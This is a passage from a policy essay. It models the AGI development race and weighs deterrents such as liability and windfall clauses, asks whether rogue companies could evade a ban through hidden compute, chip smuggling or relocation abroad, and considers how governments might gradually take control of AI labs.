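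The result depends on each player believing that the other will deploy if it does not. If both could wait, waiting would reduce the risk, and D would matter. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, which starts before the race begins. In that model, both sides can stably hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain.

A company's incentive to race also depends on whether the winner takes everything. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes one view that rivals will invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they did with earlier technologies, and another that AGI is different and the leader could keep its advantage permanently. In Tan's model, a follower that could expect half the value would have no reason to race.

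In the model, only shared costs cancel, so other deterrents can still keep companies out. The leader gains less if it can keep little of the value it creates or faces seizure without compensation, but neither makes the follower worse off. If a company could keep only Nordhaus's average for innovators, 2.2% of the $5 trillion, it would expect $55 billion from a $100 billion investment. It would stay out unless it would also lose something else by being beaten, such as its existing business.

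### Liability of 2D, and the effect of small disasters

In Tan's model, liability can stop the race if the leader alone pays it. That player would have to put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The payment has to come first because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe.

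Tan bases the amount on what a planner who cared about both players would do. The planner would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and in the example would wait until AGI was worth $20.2 trillion. A liability of 2D, or $20 trillion, makes the leader wait just as long. In the equations, the leader pays this sum only if the AGI proves unsafe. If the leader were certain to forfeit it, half as much would be enough.

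Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D in practice. A smaller liability would still help, but it would have to be very large. If AGI were worth $5 trillion, the leader would need to risk $4.8 trillion for leading to be no better than following. That is 16 times the assets of the $300 billion company in the earlier example.

A "windfall clause", which commits the winner to give part of its gains to others, would also work. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49.5% of the value for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. Kapelko points out that such remedies need somebody with the power to enforce them, and there is no world government. Enforcement is less of a problem for companies within one country, although their government might not want to slow them down.

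Tan also predicts that small disasters will not stop the race by themselves. An accident might convince the players that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this only raises D, which cancels out. The accident could even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. It believes deploying first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 trillion to the player if D is $10 trillion, and $2 trillion if D is $20 trillion. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

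An accident could also lower π, the players' estimate of the chance that AGI is safe, which would weaken their incentive to race. But in the basic example they would stop racing only if they put that chance below 2%. Tan allows for one important exception, since a disaster might lead regulators to impose liability or prize-sharing. This matters more for companies than for states, because companies have a government above them that can change the rules.

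### Other models of the race

Tan's players decide only when to deploy, whereas the companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the arrival of AGI. With more companies in the race, more of the industry's resources go into speed.

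They find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Tan's argument, but it applies only when there are enough competitors. With fewer, AGI still has a positive expected value for the companies that pursue it.

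The two models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. In Tan's, a player that waits only lets the other one deploy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit itself to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In their model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a small field they can also make it safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Cutting companies' funding in such a field could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came.

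An earlier model gives poor returns much more power to stop the race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treat it as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. Teams try to maximise their chance of winning but refuse to make an expected loss. Team *i*'s chance of winning is

pᵢ = aᵢ·xᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here *x* is the amount of research each team does, *a* is the team's highest possible chance of success, and *b* measures how difficult the research is. If *c* is the cost of a unit of research as a fraction of the prize, a team can break even only while total research stays below a/c − b. The team for which this limit is highest does research up to it, and the others stay out because they would lose money.

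Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a unit of research costs $10 billion, and b is 1 for both teams. The stronger team has a maximum chance of 50%, which gives it a limit of four units. The weaker team has a maximum chance of 40%, which gives it a limit of three. The stronger team spends $40 billion and has a 40% chance of winning, so its expected winnings equal its cost. The weaker team spends nothing. An 80% tax on the prize would make the stronger team give up too.

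In Naudé and Dimitri's model, no team races at an expected loss, because it can stay out and get zero. They worry about a dangerous AGI, but they leave the harm it could do out of the teams' payoffs. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player that stays out still faces the catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that greater danger can also make companies more careful. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has moved ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore reduces the risk to itself, at least until its rival overtakes it.

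Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The companies cannot sustain restraint if the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between these limits, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects from the other.

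Real companies say they would like to be in the second situation. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. These statements suggest that some of the pressure to continue comes from rivals rather than from the value of AGI itself, although companies give up little by making them while everyone is still racing.

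### Which companies would be left

A deterrent would affect some companies more than others, and those expecting the largest losses would probably stop first. The companies that went on might be the ones that were most optimistic about the technology, had the least to lose in court, or cared least about profit.

A company's exposure to damages depends partly on its size, because bankruptcy limits what it pays. For a company with $10 billion of assets, a 1% chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of only $100 million, compared with $3 billion for the $300 billion company. The same liability law could therefore discourage an established company but barely affect a start-up, if the start-up could raise the money to compete.

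Profit may not be the main motive either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends treating the leaders of AI companies as broadly rational people who think that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate. Such a person might accept a loss that an ordinary investor would not, and may still care about safety. The saviour premium is largest for people who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who justify competing in this way.

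Motives can matter a lot in Naudé and Dimitri's model. If the stronger team in the example wanted profit rather than victory, it would cut its spending to $8 billion, and the weaker team would enter and spend $22 billion. The weaker team would then have a 22% chance of winning, compared with 10% for the stronger team.

One reckless company can also make the others less careful. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their technology, when the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. In this model, a player that is more careful than its rivals reduces its chance of winning without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, at the level chosen by the one that most wants to win.

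Honest mistakes can have a similar effect even if every company is equally careful and wants the same thing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the member with the most favourable view of the action, and that view is likely to be too favourable.

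Suppose ten companies each estimate the risk that AGI would cause a catastrophe. The true risk is 20%, and building AGI is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%, so nobody should build it. The companies' estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each company then has a 16% chance of putting the risk below 10% and going ahead. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company goes ahead is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. If the companies averaged their estimates and decided together, the chance that they would go ahead would be less than 0.1%.

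Now suppose that a new liability law makes building worthwhile only if the risk is below 5%.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk at which a company builds | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a given company builds | 16% | 7% |
| Chance that at least one of ten builds | 82% | 50% |
| Average risk estimate of those that build | about 5% | about 2% |

The law helps, since there is now an even chance that nobody builds. But the companies that still build are more badly mistaken than those that would have built without the law, and they would probably take fewer precautions.

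Real companies' errors are correlated, because the companies read much of the same research and hire from the same small group of people. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 16% before the law and 7% after it. A company that is alone in its optimism also has to persuade investors and cloud providers to support it.

### Would a smaller field be slower and safer?

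The main reason to think deterrence would work even if the boldest companies wanted to carry on is that they need outside money, and most of the people who provide it want a return. If some companies dropped out, the rest might also feel less pressure to hurry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large this effect could be. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. With two laboratories racing, that period lasts 27.7 months and carries a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three it lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%, and with four or five it lasts 14.6 months and the risk is 81%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

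The laboratories in Gan's model are identical, so the two that remain are no more reckless than the one that left. They devote 11% of their compute to making AI more capable, down from 50% when there were three. If the remaining two were bolder and stayed at 50%, the period would still last 18 months and, under Gan's main assumptions, the risk would still be 75%. Deterring only the more cautious companies could therefore cancel the whole benefit of having fewer laboratories.

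The models disagree about what happens when companies leave:

| Model | If companies leave the race | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Slower and safer | Each company has fewer rivals to overtake |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slower and safer | Less of the industry's resources goes into speed |
| Tan | No change while two remain | The shared risk still cancels |
| Naudé and Dimitri | No change unless the strongest team leaves | The weaker teams were not investing anyway |
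| Polborn | Riskier, until only one is left | With fewer rivals, a small advantage is more likely to decide the winner |

In one of Polborn's examples, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and a small advantage nearly decides who wins. His formula then gives a 21% risk of catastrophe with ten players and 42% with two, even if the players settle on the safest stable outcome. A single developer would be safer because it would have nobody to beat.

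Whether a real company would go on depends partly on what happens to the chips and researchers of a company that stops. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about a fifth of the combined computing power of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If Anthropic stopped and its chips stood idle, that total would fall by about a fifth. If its cloud providers rented the chips to its rivals, the total would not fall immediately. Researchers can move even more easily. When the start-up Inflection AI gave up competing at the frontier in March 2024, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. But the industry was growing quickly then, and a deterrent that affected every company would leave fewer companies to hire researchers and less money to rent chips.

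The best test would be to follow the remaining companies after a major developer left because of a law or poor returns. If their spending on chips and research fell or stayed level, the field would have slowed. If they took over most of the departing company's resources and spent a smaller share on safety, selection would probably be the larger effect. It would also help to know whether investors kept supporting companies whose leaders openly put winning ahead of profit.

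Until there is such a case, the strength of the deterrent is probably the best guide. A mild deterrent might remove one or two cautious companies while leaving plenty of money for their rivals, which could make the race more dangerous without slowing it much. A deterrent strong enough to drive away most investors would slow even the boldest company, unless a wealthy owner or a government was willing to fund it.

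## Companies that build without permission

A wealthy owner could keep paying for AGI development after other investors left. But if the government banned the work, the company would also have to avoid being shut down. It could continue in secret at home, move to a country that allowed the work, or follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose.

Only the company that works in secret is certain to be a rogue developer. A company that moves abroad might break no law there, although it might violate export controls or an international ban. A company that obeys the letter of the rules breaks no law. Nvidia did this with its H20 chip, which it designed to fall just within American limits on chip sales to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them too. An AI developer could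 likewise train a model slightly below a legal compute limit, then let it use more computing power for each answer. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might have to monitor how companies run models as well as how they train them.

### What the company would need

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute used for the most intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed, which is typical for training, performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. The table shows roughly what a company would need to finish one run within a year.

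| Size of run | H100s | Power | Price of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 8,000 | 10 megawatts | $0.14 billion |
| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre's proposed limit) | 80,000 | 100 megawatts | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁸ operations | 800,000 | 1 gigawatt | $14 billion |

The power figures are based on an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The prices are based on a smuggling case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI puts this at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or $18,000 each. Smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the normal price, so an illegal buyer might pay $2 billion to $3 billion for enough of them to reach Aguirre's limit.

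A billionaire could afford that, but one training run is only a small part of what a frontier developer spends on compute. Anthropic's compute spending is now nearly $40 billion a year and grows about fourfold annually, according to Epoch AI. A rogue company might need far less if it imitated existing models, but it couldn't reach AGI by imitation if nobody had built AGI yet.

Electricity is easier to buy than chips, but a hundred megawatts, enough to supply about 80,000 American homes, is difficult to use unnoticed. The utility would know about the connection, and local planners would probably know about the building.

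The company would also need people who can do frontier research. Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anybody noticing, because there are so few of them. A company would have the same problem, and it couldn't offer its recruits legal protection.

Each recruit is also a potential informer. Suppose every employee has a 1% chance each year of reporting the project. If the company employs 200 people, the chance that none reports it for two years is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. With 20 employees, the chance is 67%. The 1% is invented, and colleagues may influence one another, but a small team is much more likely to keep the secret.

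Chips are probably the tightest constraint on an unauthorised company at present. A company that needs 80,000 or more advanced chips has to get them from a very concentrated industry and then house and power them. By comparison, one rich backer could supply the money, and a few dozen committed researchers might keep quiet. If the number of chips needed fell far enough, finding skilled people who would stay silent might become the harder problem.

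### Why a hidden AGI is hard to sell

A company that broke the ban successfully would still have to earn its money back. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to anyone who opens an account, and large customers want contracts, technical support and a supplier they can sue. A secret company couldn't advertise, and its customers would risk prosecution. It also couldn't raise money on the stock market as Anthropic did, because a listed company has to publish its accounts.

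In the earlier example, AGI was worth $5 trillion and the company had a 10% chance of building it. If a rogue company could try for only $10 billion, it would need to keep $100 billion, or 2% of the value, to break even. Earning that much from secret sales of $1 billion a year would take a century.

A hidden company could instead use the AGI to make products to sell, such as software or drug designs, or to invest. This is the most plausible way for it to profit, because buyers need not know how it did the work. But it would need even more chips to run the AGI on a large scale, and a small company with extraordinary output would attract attention from competitors and tax inspectors.

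The commercial problem matters less to owners who want fame, power or influence over how AGI turns out, and these owners are among the most likely to continue after others stop. The problem also largely disappears for a company that moves abroad, because it could sell openly to local customers and to anyone in a country that did not enforce the ban.

### How a fixed compute limit loses force

A ban with a fixed compute limit grows weaker as developers learn to do more with less. If AGI needs N operations when the ban starts, the limit is L, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a training run for AGI will fit under the limit after

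t = log(N/L) / log(r) years

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for r, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher main estimate. It compares the cheapest models to reach each level of capability over time and weights the trends by judgement. The median trend gives 16.

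Suppose AGI needs 10²⁸ operations when the ban starts, which is ten times Aguirre's limit.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until AGI fits under 10²⁷ | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | Time until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.6 years |
| 10× | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 50× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If the compute needed to train AGI started at 10²⁸ FLOP and fell at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, a legal training run could produce AGI after a year, and a fairly small data centre could do so a year later. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, but starting from 10³⁰ FLOP would add only two years.

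The table probably overstates how quickly a real ban would lose its effect, because its rates come from an industry that spends enormous sums on research. A ban would remove much of that money, and Barnett's version would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

Developers limited to small training runs may also benefit less than the headline rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

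Epoch AI takes this seriously but notes that the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. It also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and better data would help a rogue company. Distilling a stronger model, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, can give similar results with much less compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute.

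Regulators can respond by lowering the limit. Researchers have proposed international agreements that set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. But 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a limit that low would require governments to track very small groups of chips. Even if the limit stayed the same, governments would have more models to supervise as companies spent more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

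### What the authorities can see

Investigators could look for a rogue company in several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registries | Who bought the chips | The trail can end when the buyer resells them |
| Electricity use | A large load that hardly varies | Cryptocurrency mines and some factories look similar |
| Satellite images | Unusually large cooling equipment | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
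| Cloud records | Who rents many chips at once | The provider may not know the real customer |
| Staff movements | Experts who leave public work together | People change jobs for many reasons |
| Whistleblowers | What the project is for | Somebody has to take the risk |

Chip records are the natural place to start because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, they could halt production.

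Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming the owners, and could not place the other 3.4 million even that precisely. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It was looking only for very large sites, so a government with legal powers could do better.

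Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, but they caution that this figure depends on a single analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images partly because public lists of data centres are incomplete.

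Electricity records could then narrow the search. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, but millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project of any size, and governments could protect them almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including interviews and leaks, as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers are also more likely than satellites to reveal what a company is training, since a legal data centre and an illegal one can look the same from above.

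Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam nonprofit, compared eight proposals for verifying an international agreement. Seven include inspectors inside known data centres, six include satellite searches for unknown ones, five include protections for whistleblowers, and only two include monitoring where researchers work. The proposals focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones, although finding them is the task most likely to fail as training becomes cheaper.

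The proposals mainly concern governments that hide work from one another. It is harder for a company to hide from its own government, because officials can search its premises, question its staff under oath and demand records from its bank and power supplier without negotiating access with a foreign state. They could also order a cloud provider to disconnect it, so even OpenAI or Anthropic could not simply ignore a ban.

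### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could completely rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owners actively concealed it, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. By their calculation, tracing the remaining chips as far as possible would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, and a single project could reach it only by acquiring nearly every missing chip.

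The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has studied the possibility of a hidden Chinese government project as part of Plan A, its proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that even if China used the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

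The group gives an 80% chance that, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States finding unambiguous evidence. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for detection. That is almost as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but it would be a small share of the world's compute by the time of the agreement.

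The estimate of more than a decade depends on when the agreement starts and how well it works. The group assumes that the United States enforces it competently, that both countries restrict research into better algorithms, and that the agreement begins about a year before AI can automate coding. If it began after AI had started to speed up AI research, a hidden project would be much more worrying. The group says its members disagreed about this part of the analysis and remain very uncertain.

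A decisive advantage over other countries is also harder to achieve than AGI, so the decade is a poor guide to how soon a hidden project might build AGI. If AGI took only one training run of 10²⁸ operations, 1.5 million H100s could finish it in a little over six months. The project would need much longer if it had to do most of the research itself.

A company would almost certainly have fewer chips than a state, because it couldn't use military sites or order citizens to keep quiet. If it had 1% of the 1.5 million chips that China might have, it could use those 15,000 chips for a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, by the earlier calculation. That is somewhat above a level that the largest known runs have probably passed.

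### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because mining, like building AGI, requires many specialised chips and a lot of power. Miners earn new coins by running vast numbers of calculations. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021. The government cracked down in May and June, and China's measured share fell to zero in July and August. But it rose to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022.

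Cambridge located miners in participating groups by their internet addresses, so some Chinese miners may have seemed to disappear only because they hid their location. But many did stop, since the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between May and July. It recovered by the end of the year, partly because miners shipped their machines abroad. The American share rose from 17% in April to 38% in January, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18% in August before falling to 13%.

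China's ban on Bitcoin mining has never fully worked. In November 2025, Reuters cited an industry estimate that China again had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining. In early 2022, mining used more than 10 gigawatts worldwide, so China's 21% share at the time would have used over 2 gigawatts, enough to power more than a million H100s. Using that much electricity evidently does not guarantee that a ban will be enforced, especially if local officials benefit from the business or have spare power to sell.

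But mining is much easier to hide than frontier training. Mining machines can work almost independently, so miners can spread them across hundreds of sites, whereas the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and usually sit close together. Miners also need little expertise, and they can sell a coin anywhere in the world within minutes. Better methods for training across distant sites would make the two activities more alike, and leading AI companies continue to publish research on them.

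The mining precedent is more informative about relocation. Miners moved tens of thousands of machines across borders within months because other countries had cheap power and no ban. An AI company would need larger buildings and stronger network connections, but an existing data centre abroad could provide both. The host country may not stay welcoming, however. Kazakhstan cut miners' electricity when its grid ran short of power.

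### He Jiankui's secret experiment

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed that a small team can break a widely accepted prohibition before anyone stops them. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born the following year. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

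He Jiankui had worked on the project for about two years. Several American scientists knew of his plans or the pregnancy, but none of them made it public. Some had advised him against it, and others had thought it wasn't their place to intervene. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* broke the news after finding an entry in a register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui then released videos about the birth.

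The case is evidence against relying on colleagues to report a project. It also shows that profit may matter little, because He Jiankui wanted to be first and expected recognition. Someone with the same motive would have a reason to reveal AGI soon after building it, which would solve the problem of a hidden product but expose the builder to punishment.

He Jiankui needed only a few colleagues, a fertility clinic and a gene-editing technique that thousands of laboratories already used. An AGI project would currently need at least a billion dollars of equipment, so his success is weak evidence that an unauthorised company could build AGI now. It would be a much closer precedent if a small team could train AGI on a few hundred chips. Authorities punished him only after the gene-edited children had been born, and punishment for building AGI might also come too late.

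### Smuggled and rented chips

The trade in export-controlled chips is the best evidence on whether an unauthorised company could obtain enough chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

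Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Drawing on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, it then assumed that the authorities and journalists had discovered between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%. This assumption is the main reason the range is so wide. This method gave a median of about 530,000. Epoch AI also estimated how many chips Chinese dealers had sold, which gave about 700,000, and it combined the two ranges to reach its central figure of 660,000. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may not have gone to China.

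Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for most of the alleged diversion. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centres, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 missing chips as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. In a smaller case, Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million (CNAS, 2025).

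The Megaspeed investigation has since grown. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the company arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments, and that the US Justice Department is criminally investigating whether the chips reached China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed also sold Chinese customers remote access to American chips outside China.

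Renting chips in this way was generally legal, so companies could obey the rule while defeating its purpose. *The China syndrome* cites research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, showing that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have trained AI at data centres across Southeast Asia.

The United States tightened the rule in November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send any such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or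 Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The new rule still controls supplying hardware rather than renting it. It also depends largely on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the government license remote access directly, but the Senate has yet to approve it.

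The present rule would be a weak obstacle to an American company that wanted to escape a ban at home. If the company built a data centre in Malaysia, it might qualify for the rule's exception for American companies, although its suppliers would have to report the shipments. A government serious about a ban would need to close that route as well.

The chip trade shows that strict rules can be evaded on a very large scale. The 660,000 H100-equivalents amount to slightly more compute than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, though they are spread among many buyers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and their customers can install the chips openly, an advantage that a rogue company at home would lack. The smugglers have to avoid American enforcement only until the chips arrive.

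### Could a rogue company reach the frontier?

The best argument that an unauthorised company could not build AGI in secret is that, at today's costs, it would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the power to run them and enough experts to use them well. Each of these would leave evidence with a different organisation, and one suspicious supplier or employee could end the project. A company with enough resources would probably already be too well known to escape notice. Few investors would fund a product that the company could neither advertise nor sell openly.

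Leading companies also have much to lose by defying a ban. Anthropic's owners, for example, could keep much of the company's value if it went on selling existing models legally. A ban that let companies keep using safe models would therefore be easier to enforce than one that shut them down entirely. Barnett's proposal would allow this, partly to reduce the cost to the economy.

These points make a secret project at today's frontier unlikely if the government tries to enforce the ban, but they become weaker if training comes to need less compute. Barnett and Scher note that AI projects are highly visible as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. In the earlier example, if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, then within about two years 10,000 H100s would be enough to train AGI. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of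 that size.

A stolen model could shorten the process further. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, take up about a terabyte for the best openly available models, which fits on a portable drive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign governments would require unprecedented security. A thief would get only what the victim had already built, so the danger would be much greater if governments imposed the ban after somebody had trained AGI, or a model that could do most of the remaining research. Barnett writes that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

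A lenient host country would help a rogue company most in the near term, because the company could openly recruit staff, sell its products and use power from the public grid. Suitable sites may already exist, since American companies are considering frontier data centres overseas, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such projects could put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region.

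The host would still depend on imported chips. The United States and its allies could stop supplying new ones and threaten sanctions, which might dissuade a small country with little to gain. They would find it harder to remove chips already there, or to pressure a large country that made its own. The host might also want more than taxes in return for resisting that pressure. It might demand access to the AGI and a say in how the company used it, which would put the company under another government's control.

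## How a government project can start without a crisis

A company's home government can also gain control over its work, even if the company has obeyed every rule and nothing has gone wrong. A state project can start in two main ways. A shock can make leaders willing to spend money and use powers that they would have refused to consider a month earlier. Alternatively, officials can make many small decisions over several years. One agency asks to see test results, another pays for a secure data centre, and the military specifies in a contract what a model must do. Most of the arrangements can then exist before anyone has to decide to build AGI.

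The gradual route is politically easier, but it may not produce a project large enough to build AGI.

### Control before ownership

In the United States, the gradual route would probably be soft nationalisation, which leaves companies in private hands. The researchers who introduced the term list many policy tools that a state could combine to increase its influence over an industry. The mildest include reporting rules and resident inspectors, like those at nuclear power stations. Stronger ones include government seats on company boards and a state monopoly on distributing the technology. The researchers expect the US government to add such tools as its security worries grow, and to nationalise companies completely only as a last resort.

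The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how governments might increase their control over AI labs in stages: first visibility, then conditional permission, then operational integration, and finally ownership, but only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

Visibility means that officials know what companies are doing, because companies report their large computing clusters and serious incidents and let officials test their models. The legal basis is often an existing power to gather information, such as the part of the Defense Production Act that President Biden used in his 2023 order, but governments can also rely on voluntary agreements. Testing is cheap compared with building AI, and it gives the state its own evidence of what models can do, along with staff who understand them. But a later government can easily undo these rules, as President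 Trump did when he revoked Biden's order. That order had been the only binding federal regulation specifically for frontier AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

With conditional permission, the government can stop a company from training or releasing a model until the company meets certain terms. The terms might limit a dangerous model to vetted users or forbid the company to publish the weights. A general licensing system would need a new law, but export controls and security classification already let officials restrict who receives sensitive technology. This veto can't make a company build anything, but it is useful in negotiations.

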